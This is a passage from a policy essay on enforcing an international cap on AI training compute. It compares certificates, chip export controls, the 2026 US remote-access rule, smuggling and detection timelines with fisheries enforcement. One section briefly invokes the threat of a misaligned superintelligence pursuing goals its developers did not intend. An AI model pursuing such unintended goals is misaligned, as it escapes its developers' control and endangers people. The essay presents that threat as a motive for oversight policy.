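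| Entry | What it would help officials check | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and the people who control it | Whether they are on a blacklist | Company registers |
| Site, operator and dates | Whether the host state is reliable | Operator and host regulator |
| Chips and hours used | The most FLOP the run could have used | Operator's logs, checked by inspectors |
| Parameters and training tokens | A second estimate of the FLOP | Inspectors with access to the code and data |
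| Earlier models used as a base or to produce training data | Whether an illegal run lies behind a legal one | Certificates for those models |
| Fingerprint of the finished file | Whether the certificate belongs to this model | Inspectors who receive the file |

Comparing the two estimates of FLOP would make lying harder. Suppose the developer claims to have trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D gives 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap. H100s working at half their full speed in a 16-bit format would need about 505,000 chip-hours. If the operator's logs show that the developer used 2.8 million chip-hours, it has to explain the other 2.3 million.

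It might reply that it used the rest to run finished models for customers. Inspectors would therefore have to add up all the work at the site, much as CATCH adds up the fish on a certificate. Fisheries officials look for more fish than the certificates allow, but AI inspectors would instead look for chip-hours missing from both the certificates and the customer records. If the logs showed 1.5 million chip-hours spent running models for customers, about 800,000 would remain unexplained, enough for a hidden training run of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

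The entry on earlier models would serve the same purpose as the factory's statement about the squid rings. Without it, a company might take a model trained above the cap, adjust it slightly and declare only the adjustment. With it, the company would have to attach the original model's certificate, and if there were none, officials would refuse the new model too. The AI Act's preamble already counts computation used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's total.

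### Who could vouch for it

Self-certification by the developer would be the cheapest guarantee and the weakest. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish it from third-party certification and warn that a certificate can become merely symbolic, without changing what a company does. A developer at risk of losing a large market would have a strong reason to produce such a certificate.

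The host state is the nearest equivalent of the flag state. It can enter the data centre, require logs and punish false statements. But a host that wants foreign customers may validate any certificate, as a lax ship registry does. Importing states could accept a host's certificates only after reviewing its regulator, and stop accepting them if the host ignored their questions. This would copy the best feature of the fishing system, in which everyone who uses a state's flag faces consequences if that state answers poorly.

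Data-centre operators have the usage records, but they may be reluctant to report customers they want to keep. The strongest arrangement would combine the operator's tamper-proof logs with checks by the treaty's own inspectors. A lawful developer in a country outside the treaty should be able to invite those inspectors directly, even if its government refused to take part. Otherwise the treaty would shut out lawful developers because of their governments' choices, as the United States did when it barred shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods from countries it had not certified.

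Inspectors would have to come before or during the training run, because nobody can reconstruct the run from the finished model file. By contrast, tests on squid at the border can confirm its species and sometimes narrow down where it came from.

Even a valid certificate might accompany the wrong model. Kadis (2026), answering for the Commission, reports that the North Pacific fishing body has recorded seven cases of two vessels with the same name and number. A developer could likewise get a small model certified, then secretly serve a larger one over the internet to customers, who would see only its answers. Inspectors could run the certified file on their own machines and compare its answers with those from the public service. Large differences would justify inspecting the servers.

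### Models that need no seller or market

Copied models would be the first challenge for a certificate requirement. Someone could download a model trained above the cap, rename it, change it slightly and offer it as new. Nothing visible in its weights would show where it was trained. With a certificate requirement, nobody would need to trace the copy, since a hospital or bank could refuse any large model that lacked a certificate. The requirement would do much less about individuals who ran the copy at home, and they could easily find it if the developer had released it openly.

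Open release also removes the sale that the condition depends on. The AI Act covers models that companies supply free of charge as part of a business. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, the Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. But a developer with no assets, staff or customers in the EU could ignore a fine. Treaty states could order hosts on their territory to remove the files and forbid companies to use them, but by then copies would exist elsewhere.

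A developer that uses the model only inside the company is even harder to reach. It might have the model design drugs or write software, and sell only the results. The AI Act's preamble indicates that purely internal use may not count as putting a model on the market, if that use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights in the EU. A drug regulator could ask the company which models it had used, because the company needs approval to sell the drug. Regulators have no similar opportunity to question a company that uses the model to improve its next one.

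Governments depend even less on selling into a market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the AI Act excludes systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Trager and colleagues also limit their proposal to civilian AI. A state that trained a model above the cap for its own army would therefore lose nothing under either.

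The effect on a commercial developer depends on what treaty states refuse. In an invented example, training a model above the cap would bring a developer an extra $100 million in profit, $60 million of it from customers in treaty states. Training in a country outside the treaty adds $5.6 million to its costs. If treaty states refuse only that model, the developer still gains $34.4 million from the rest of the world. If they refuse everything it sells, and its lawful models would otherwise have earned $50 million there, it is $15.6 million worse off.

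Treaty states would therefore do better to close their markets to the whole company, as the EU does to a whole flag. The developer in this example has $50 million of lawful business to lose, but a start-up that had never sold anything in a treaty state would be in Cambodia's position and might go ahead.

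## Withholding chips, insurance and services

A developer that keeps its model private may have nothing to sell in a treaty state, but it still has to buy or rent chips. Governments can therefore also withhold what an evader needs, and the pressure is greatest when the evader can't find a substitute.

### Insurance for tankers

An international convention requires a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil to have insurance against spills. Twelve mutual insurers, the International Group of P&I Clubs, cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The G7's price cap on Russian oil relied on that concentration. From December 2022, insurers and shipping companies in the participating countries could handle a cargo only if it sold at or below the cap, initially $60 a barrel for crude.

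Many owners went elsewhere for insurance. Some bought it from Russian insurers whose ability to pay for a large spill is hard to verify, and others carried worthless certificates. A Norwegian firm called Ro Marine, for example, issued certificates to tankers even though it had no licence to sell insurance.

In December 2024, Britain, Denmark, Sweden, Poland, Finland and Estonia announced that they would ask suspected shadow-fleet tankers for proof of insurance in the English Channel, the Danish straits and the Gulf of Finland, and would act on refusals to answer. Britain and the European Union have since sanctioned hundreds of tankers. But a captain can answer with a false certificate, and a coastal state usually can't stop a passing foreign ship just because its insurance looks doubtful, so the checks are better for identifying suspect ships than for stopping them.

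### Subsidies for fishing fleets

Governments can also stop paying for illegal fishing. Spain and the EU unwittingly funded it by subsidising the Vidal companies. The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, in force since 15 September 2025, forbids members from subsidising a vessel or operator found to have engaged in IUU fishing. The flag state, a regional fisheries body, or a coastal state (for its own waters) can make that finding. The subsidy must then stop for at least as long as the penalty or blacklisting lasts. The agreement also bans subsidies for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages.

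The agreement is too new to have shown much effect. It depends on somebody making the finding, which a lax flag state won't do. It will lapse in 2029 unless members adopt broader rules by then or decide to keep it.

An AI treaty could copy the ban by denying tax breaks, cheap land and state loans to any data-centre operator that had hosted a training run above the cap. This would bind only the treaty's members. A host country outside the treaty could keep subsidising these operators, although it might lose loans from members' development banks.

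### Why chips are easier to withhold

Shipyards in dozens of countries can build or repair a trawler, and a trawler lasts for decades. The Thunder was about 45 years old when it sank. Advanced AI chips come from a much narrower supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, and by a commonly quoted estimate, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory the chips need.

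One group held roughly 90% of marine insurance, which made that market about as concentrated as chip manufacturing, but tankers still got around it. Someone can quickly set up a sham insurer with a website and a stamp, and its certificates will serve their purpose until a tanker runs aground. Chips take much longer to replace, because a fake chip can't train a model and a country would need many years to build its own equivalent of TSMC. Without ASML's best machines, it would also struggle to make competitive chips in large numbers.

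China is the main exception. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the American export-control agency BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. That is far too few to replace Nvidia worldwide, but a training run that exceeds a low compute cap can need few chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At half that speed, the example run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 1,650 of these chips for 90 days, less than 1% of a year's output at Kessler's limit. If China stayed outside a treaty and sold chips to anyone, controls by the other suppliers would restrain the largest runs but do little against runs a few times over the cap.

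### Two designs for a chip treaty

The AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in a 2025 paper on institutions for frontier AI. The agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons accept inspections and keep access to civilian nuclear technology. An International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest similar export restrictions, but Belfield makes access to chips the main reason for governments to join.

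Under Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre. There would be a presumption of approval for sales between parties and a presumption of denial for sales to non-parties, which officials would refuse unless they had a good reason to allow them.

Under Belfield's agreement, a government that joined but let its regulator stop working could lose its certificate and, with it, access to new chips. Under Article VI, the same government would still start with a presumption of approval, although inspectors would know where its chips were. Belfield's condition seems better suited to the problem of flags of convenience, because it makes access to new chips depend on enforcing the rules as well as signing them. Article VI is stronger on tracking, which any certificate system would depend on.

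Both designs require supplier states to block profitable sales by their own companies. An agreement between the United States and China would cover Nvidia's chip designs and Huawei's factories, but TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory makers are regulated by other governments, which would have to join or at least follow the same export rules.

### The American rule of November 2026

The United States now uses chip exports to control training abroad, though for its own security rather than to enforce a treaty. Chinese companies could rent chips abroad because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. BIS repeated this advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Quartz (2026) reported that guidance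 in May 2026 covered chips sold to companies headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere. Those companies could still rent chips abroad.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built its business on putting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and renting the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

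The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came out on 16 November and took effect three days later. It has two main controls. The first applies worldwide and requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The second requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, unless an exemption applies. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

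BIS gives military and intelligence risks as its reason, arguing that rented chips can train models that help develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. It chose the five countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may reach users the United States wants to exclude.

The worldwide control also covers chips after delivery. If a data centre begins selling a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review these applications case by case, so it may approve some rentals.

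### What counts as a significant volume

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the count covers a single data centre or several networked to work as one.

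Running at half speed in a 16-bit format, 760 H100s would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 31 days and finish the example run in about five months. The American threshold is reasonable for a rule aimed at the most capable models. A treaty with the draft's low cap would need a much lower threshold, which would bring many more ordinary customers into the licensing system. Spreading training over many small sites would weaken such controls further.

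Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the shipments (monthly, according to Stan). An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Johor, but it still needs permission to rent significant capacity to a Chinese developer.

The worldwide control also leaves out "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. BIS considers these less dangerous. A customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model, so the operator has to monitor how the customer uses them. An AI treaty that exempted medical models or self-driving cars would have the same problem.

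### Pressure on host governments

The rule also lets the United States penalise countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict their imports, require more chip licences or lower their standing in the American export system. It may also put foreign companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. These penalties are close to what a chip treaty would need against a lax host country, but under the rule a single supplier, the United States, decides which governments have been lax.

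John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule an important step in closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

BIS normally drafts such rules itself, but according to its announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote this one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that the wording showed Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also accused Commerce of obstructing action on Megaspeed.

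Ten months earlier, in January, the United States had loosened its controls on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau would be refused, and replaced it with case-by-case review. The November rule also formally scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that no government ever enforced. A host deciding whether to turn away Chinese customers has to guess how long the present policy will last. A treaty would make sudden reversals harder, though a supplier could still withdraw from it.

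### The Remote Access Security Act

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates rented computing power by licensing the export or transfer of chips, and it asks how the data centre will use them. It does not license the rental contract itself. The law firm Wiley thinks the rule greatly narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, describes some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals as significant but open to challenge, so disputes over them are likely.

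The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department a firmer basis by extending its statutory power over exports to cover foreign users' remote access to controlled technology. A later administration could weaken the November rule on its own but would need Congress to repeal the Act. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. The Senate had not taken it up when the rule appeared.

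### How the affected countries responded

Malaysia had the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion) of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of the national total, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Lenders had become nervous even before the rule came out. In *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, Teoh (2026) reported on 13 November that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never appear. He may be too gloomy, since others in the industry expected data centres with more varied customers to cope better.

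Malaysia's government cooperated at first. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centres should comply with the US chip rules and that officials would inform all 117 approved projects of them, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist, and Malaysia told data centres not to host them or provide them with services. Megaspeed denies helping anyone evade the controls.

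Cooperation had limits, however. Johari asked Washington for a list of companies importing Nvidia chips, saying that Malaysia couldn't enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The supplier knows who bought the chips and the host can enter the building where they are kept, but neither can easily enforce the rule without the other's information. An AI treaty could give both this information through a shared register of chips.

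Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he would not bar companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The dispute concerns factories as well as data centres, and his position suggests that Malaysia will help control where American chips go but won't side with America against Chinese business generally.

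Singapore took a similar position. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but can help American officials carry out checks and will act against companies that use Singapore to get around the rules. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore had let BIS inspect goods and documents at Megaspeed in June 2025. This is encouraging for a treaty, because Singapore admitted foreign inspectors without being obliged to. But Singapore depends on its reputation as a trusted place to do business, and a state that attracts business by offering secrecy would have less reason to agree.

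Brazil seemed the most surprised by the licence requirement. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticised the rule for grouping Brazil with four Southeast Asian countries without explanation, and suggested that the most likely reason was a project under construction at the port of Pecém. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, wrote that the requirement could affect a supercomputer for the federal government as well as private data centres, but stressed that it is not a general ban on sales.

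### Chips already in place

Withholding chips works best before a data centre has them. The United States can't switch off machines in Johor if an operator ignores the February deadline. It can refuse to supply more chips, but that is a serious threat only if the operator wants to buy more, such as Nvidia's next chip.

A small run needs very little of the existing stock. Malaysia's 117 projects have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, including unfinished sites. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the 1,300 chips in the example run would use about 2 megawatts, or less than 0.01% of the total.

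Old chips also take years to disappear. To use invented numbers, if a country outside a treaty had 10,000 H100s when the supply stopped, and 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, it would still have about 5,900 after five years, enough for four of the example runs at once. They would be far too slow by then to compete at the frontier, but the cap applies to the number of FLOP in a run, and old chips can still perform them. A treaty would therefore need to register installed chips from the start.

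### Smuggled chips

Chips are small and valuable, so they attract smugglers. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty in a case over illegal exports of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth between October 2024 and May 2025. At 2025 prices, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s, again enough for about four of the example runs at once.

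Smuggling on this scale would supply enough chips to break a low cap, but not enough to sustain a competitor to the largest AI companies, which use hundreds of thousands. Court records also omit smugglers who were never caught. Tracking each chip to a declared site, as Article VI proposes, would help officials notice a missing shipment sooner, though they would still have to find it.

### Resentment among lawful hosts

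Chip controls also affect countries that have done nothing wrong. In November, Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of American rules, and he asked for shipping records because "we cannot simply accuse". Such countries may comply for now and look for another supplier later. Huawei's chips, even if slower, will look better to customers the more often the United States surprises them.

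A treaty could reduce the resentment by requiring supplier states to publish the conditions for access, give each government the evidence against it and restore supplies once it had fixed the problem. The EU's yellow-card system for fishing works roughly this way. A host country that followed the rules would also want something in return for losing customers, and guaranteed access to advanced chips is probably the most useful thing the supplier states could offer.

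## How much evasion, and how fast, each regime can tolerate

Many vessels have evaded fishing rules for decades, but the world still catches about as much wild fish as it did in the late 1980s. A compute cap might fail if even one developer evaded it once. Whether port inspection, blacklists and import bans are good enough to copy therefore depends on how much harm one evader can do and how quickly.

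### How much fish people catch illegally

Campaigners often say that one in five wild-caught fish is taken illegally. Global Fishing Watch's *Illegal fishing thrives out of sight. Transparency brings it into view* repeats this, with a range of 11 to 26 million tonnes a year, and credits FAO. The range comes from *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing* (Agnew, Pearce and colleagues, 2009), whose data end in 2003.

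"Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing" (2009) estimated illegal and unreported catches in 292 fisheries from surveillance, trade records, stock assessments and expert opinion. Vessels in those fisheries reported 39.0 million tonnes a year, or 46% of the world's reported marine catch, and took an estimated 5.1 to 12.0 million tonnes more. Dividing that range by 0.46 gives 11 to 26 million tonnes worldwide, worth $10 billion to $23.5 billion a year. The midpoint for the studied fisheries, 8.6 million tonnes, is about 18% of their total catch, reported and unreported.

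Scaling up this way assumes that crews in unstudied fisheries cheat as much as those in studied ones. *Review of Studies Estimating IUU Fishing and the Methodologies Utilized* (Macfadyen, Caillart and Agnew, 2016) reported concern about that step, the width of the range and the age of the data. Agnew had led the 2009 study. The review examined 44 studies that estimate IUU catches and found that many were not robust and that researchers disagreed about what to count.

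Macfadyen and colleagues doubted that a new global estimate would help much, because its margin of error would be too wide to show whether illegal fishing had risen or fallen. They suggested counting simpler things, such as vessels on blacklists and countries with EU cards. Those numbers are easy to get, but they measure enforcement at least as much as illegal fishing.

More recently, Le Billon and colleagues estimated the illicit trade at 8–15% of the marine catch in 2015–2019, worth $6.2 billion to $12.2 billion a year. They had to assume how much of the unreported catch enters that trade, so the drop from the earlier estimate doesn't prove an improvement since 2003. They also cite satellite radar images from 2017–2021, which showed at least 28,800 fishing vessels longer than 15 metres at sea at any moment. Only about a quarter were publicly visible through their tracking signals. The true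 illegal catch could be well above the estimates, although a vessel without a signal may be fishing lawfully.

### Why a fish stock can survive some cheating

The world's wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026). Although the total has been steady, fleets now work harder for the same amount of fish, and some stocks have declined sharply. Still, fishing as a whole has continued despite widespread cheating.

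Fisheries can tolerate some evasion partly because overfishing usually takes several seasons to ruin a stock, and managers can change the limits in the meantime. For example, a hypothetical stock of 1 million tonnes might replace 100,000 tonnes a year. If poachers take 20,000 tonnes a year, the regional fisheries body can hold the stock steady by setting the legal quota at 80,000, which leaves law-abiding crews with 20,000 tonnes less to catch.

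If the scientists don't know about the poaching and the body allows the full 100,000 tonnes, the stock shrinks by about 2% in the first year. They then have some years to notice the decline and correct the quota. Agnew and colleagues warn that managers who leave illegal catches out of their calculations may allow more fishing than a stock can bear. In the Mediterranean, unreported catches of bluefin tuna reached an estimated 28,600 tonnes in 2007 and contributed to a rapid decline in the stock.

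Enforcement can also improve gradually. In the Barents Sea, illegal and unreported cod catches fell from 50% to 20% of the reported catch after countries in the north-east Atlantic coordinated their port controls. In the Antarctic, IUU catches fell 89% over ten years, from 33,700 tonnes in 1996/97 to 3,600 tonnes in 2006/07, which is a success by the standards of fisheries enforcement.

### The argument that one run is too many

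Scher and colleagues would regard an 89% success rate against prohibited training as a failure. They argue that a superintelligence breakout, by anyone anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear states down even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons. The world has survived those failures, but they think it might not survive one misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

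The arithmetic depends on how dangerous a completed run would be. Suppose developers attempt ten prohibited runs and enforcers have the same, independent chance of stopping each one:

| Chance that a completed run causes a catastrophe | Overall risk if enforcers stop 80% of runs | Share they must stop to keep the overall risk to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 18% | 99% |
| 1% | 2% | 90% |
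| 0.1% | 0.2% | None |

The assumption of independence is optimistic. Once one developer has found a willing host state, others can go there too, so failures would probably cluster.

Even by Scher and colleagues' account, a run just above their cap belongs near the bottom of the table. They set the cap below the level where they expect mid-2025 methods to be dangerous, and dozens of existing models already exceed it. A run a hundred times larger would worry them far more, but it would need more chips or more time. They think sites with 10,000 H100s are probably easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The runs that are hardest to detect are therefore the least dangerous at first. But as training methods improve, a hidden run of the same size produces a more capable model and moves up the table.

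Mistakes are also harder to correct in AI training than in fishing. A fisheries body can lower next year's quota after a bad season, but governments cannot retrieve a model once people have copied its weights.

### The case for tolerating some leakage

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI's capabilities to improve quickly, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and therefore want a broad set of defences. Their priority is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence.

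If they are right, a model trained above the cap in a permissive state would be one more capable model among many. Its effects would accumulate as people adopted it, roughly as the damage from overfishing does, and governments would have time to respond. Stopping 80% of prohibited runs might then be good enough.

People who hold this view might well object to the cap itself before worrying about leaks. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expected its economic and social effects to take decades.

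But that essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome and doesn't estimate the probability of others. The case for a strict cap requires only a modest chance of a much worse outcome, and Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. A government could accept the median forecast and still want the cap as insurance.

Slow adoption is also less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because a criminal group with a copied model doesn't need the kind of approval that may take a hospital years. Scher and colleagues accept that defences may eventually catch up with some attacks, such as those on computer networks, but expect a dangerous period before they do.

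But a system strict enough to stop nearly every training run would have drawbacks even if the danger never came. Scher and colleagues acknowledge several, including lost benefits from AI, leaks of sensitive information during inspections and opportunities for authoritarian abuse. A government that places itself in the table's top two rows has good reason to accept these drawbacks. A government in the bottom row should settle for something like fisheries enforcement, or do without a cap.

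### Twenty-nine days

A cap would also leave little time to react. If a developer keeps 1,000 H100s working at 40% of their full speed (989 trillion operations a second each), they perform

1,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second

and reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the developer would get there in under three days.

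Fisheries enforcement is much slower:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP | 29 days |
| A flag state answers an EU query about a catch | Up to 30 days |
| Indonesia auctions the *Silver Sea 2* after convicting its captain | About 5 months |
| A regional fisheries body lists a vessel | Up to a year, if it waits for the annual meeting |
| ICCAT's bans on bluefin take effect after members agree on them | Up to 2 years |
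| Thailand gets its yellow card lifted | Nearly 4 years |

In 2015, Indonesian inspectors caught the Thai ship *Silver Sea 2* with a large unreported catch and its tracking system switched off, according to *Curbing IUU Fishing by Enforcing the Port State Measures Agreement* (2025). A court convicted the captain that September, and the state auctioned the ship and 1,930 tonnes of fish the following February. The five-month delay did little harm because Indonesia was holding the ship. The equivalent for AI would be to halt the training run before determining guilt.

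Punishment after the fact works better against illegal fishing than against a single training run, because fishing companies need to come back season after season. Even in fishing, it is often too weak. Le Billon and colleagues cite a 2006 calculation that fines would have to be 24 times higher to make IUU fishing unprofitable if authorities detected 20% of offences, and 74 to 173 times higher if they detected 5–10%.

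Punishment could still deter some developers. Engineers don't want to go to prison, and a company normally runs many smaller experiments before a large training run, which gives the authorities more than one chance to catch it. But no fine could make up for a catastrophe, and a founder who expects the model to bring enormous wealth or power may risk almost any penalty.

This makes prior notice much more valuable for AI than for fishing. The draft treaty requires approval before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and 1,000 H100s would pass that threshold in about seven hours. If inspectors found the cluster on the third day, the unapproved run would already be a breach. Without the rule, they would have to prove what the developer planned to do for the next 26 days.

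The draft also sets short deadlines. A government must acknowledge another party's complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council orders a challenge inspection, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Those deadlines are workable against a 1,000-chip run if somebody notices it early and the council agrees quickly. A 10,000-chip run could pass the cap before the explanation was due. None of the deadlines would apply to a host outside the treaty.

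Detection would therefore have to begin before the training run, with chip shipments, new power connections and large rental contracts. A developer that builds a new data centre gives months or years of warning, while one that rents existing chips may give only days. Scher and colleagues considered the objection that their plan leaves too many chips in place. If governments dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough capacity to break out. They kept the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and accepted a shorter warning time.

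### Boarding a ship and entering a data centre

If everything else fails, governments can sometimes stop a ship by force. Under Article 110 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. Some governments think the lack of nationality is also enough to seize the ship and prosecute the crew, while others want a further connection to the offence.

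A valid flag of convenience still protects a ship from boarding on this ground, as it did the toothfish trawler Thunder until Nigeria removed the ship from its register.

A data centre on land can't become stateless as a ship can, so foreign inspectors always need the host government's consent to enter. Countries that join the treaty give some of that consent in advance by accepting challenge inspections, but other countries don't.

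For such cases, Article XII of the draft treaty provides for "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, they must also come after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacking state must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. The Executive Council reviews each action, and the other parties agree not to treat one that complies with the article as aggression.

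The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and Article 2(4) otherwise forbids force against another state's territory unless the Security Council authorises it. Training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but that would be hard to extend to a computation that might eventually produce a dangerous system.

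The parties couldn't make a strike lawful just by agreeing among themselves that it was. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties, and a state that hadn't joined the treaty would keep its right not to be attacked.

Scher and colleagues point to precedents such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These attacks show that states sometimes use force against a dangerous technology, but they don't show that the law allows it. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

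The lawful way to use force would be through a Security Council resolution. If the United States and China led the treaty together, two of the five permanent members would already support it, but Russia, France or Britain could still veto the resolution. Even with authorisation, few governments would strike a rented hall holding 1,000 chips, because a strike could start a war, particularly if the host had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally.

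Kill switches built into the chips might allow something closer to boarding a ship. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install them in each other's large clusters, mainly to discourage either from leaving the treaty. If chip suppliers put similar switches in their exports, the suppliers could stop a prohibited run without sending anyone across a border. The host would have to accept machines that a foreign government could turn off, and its engineers might find a way to disable the switch. Chips already in use would not have a switch unless someone modified them.
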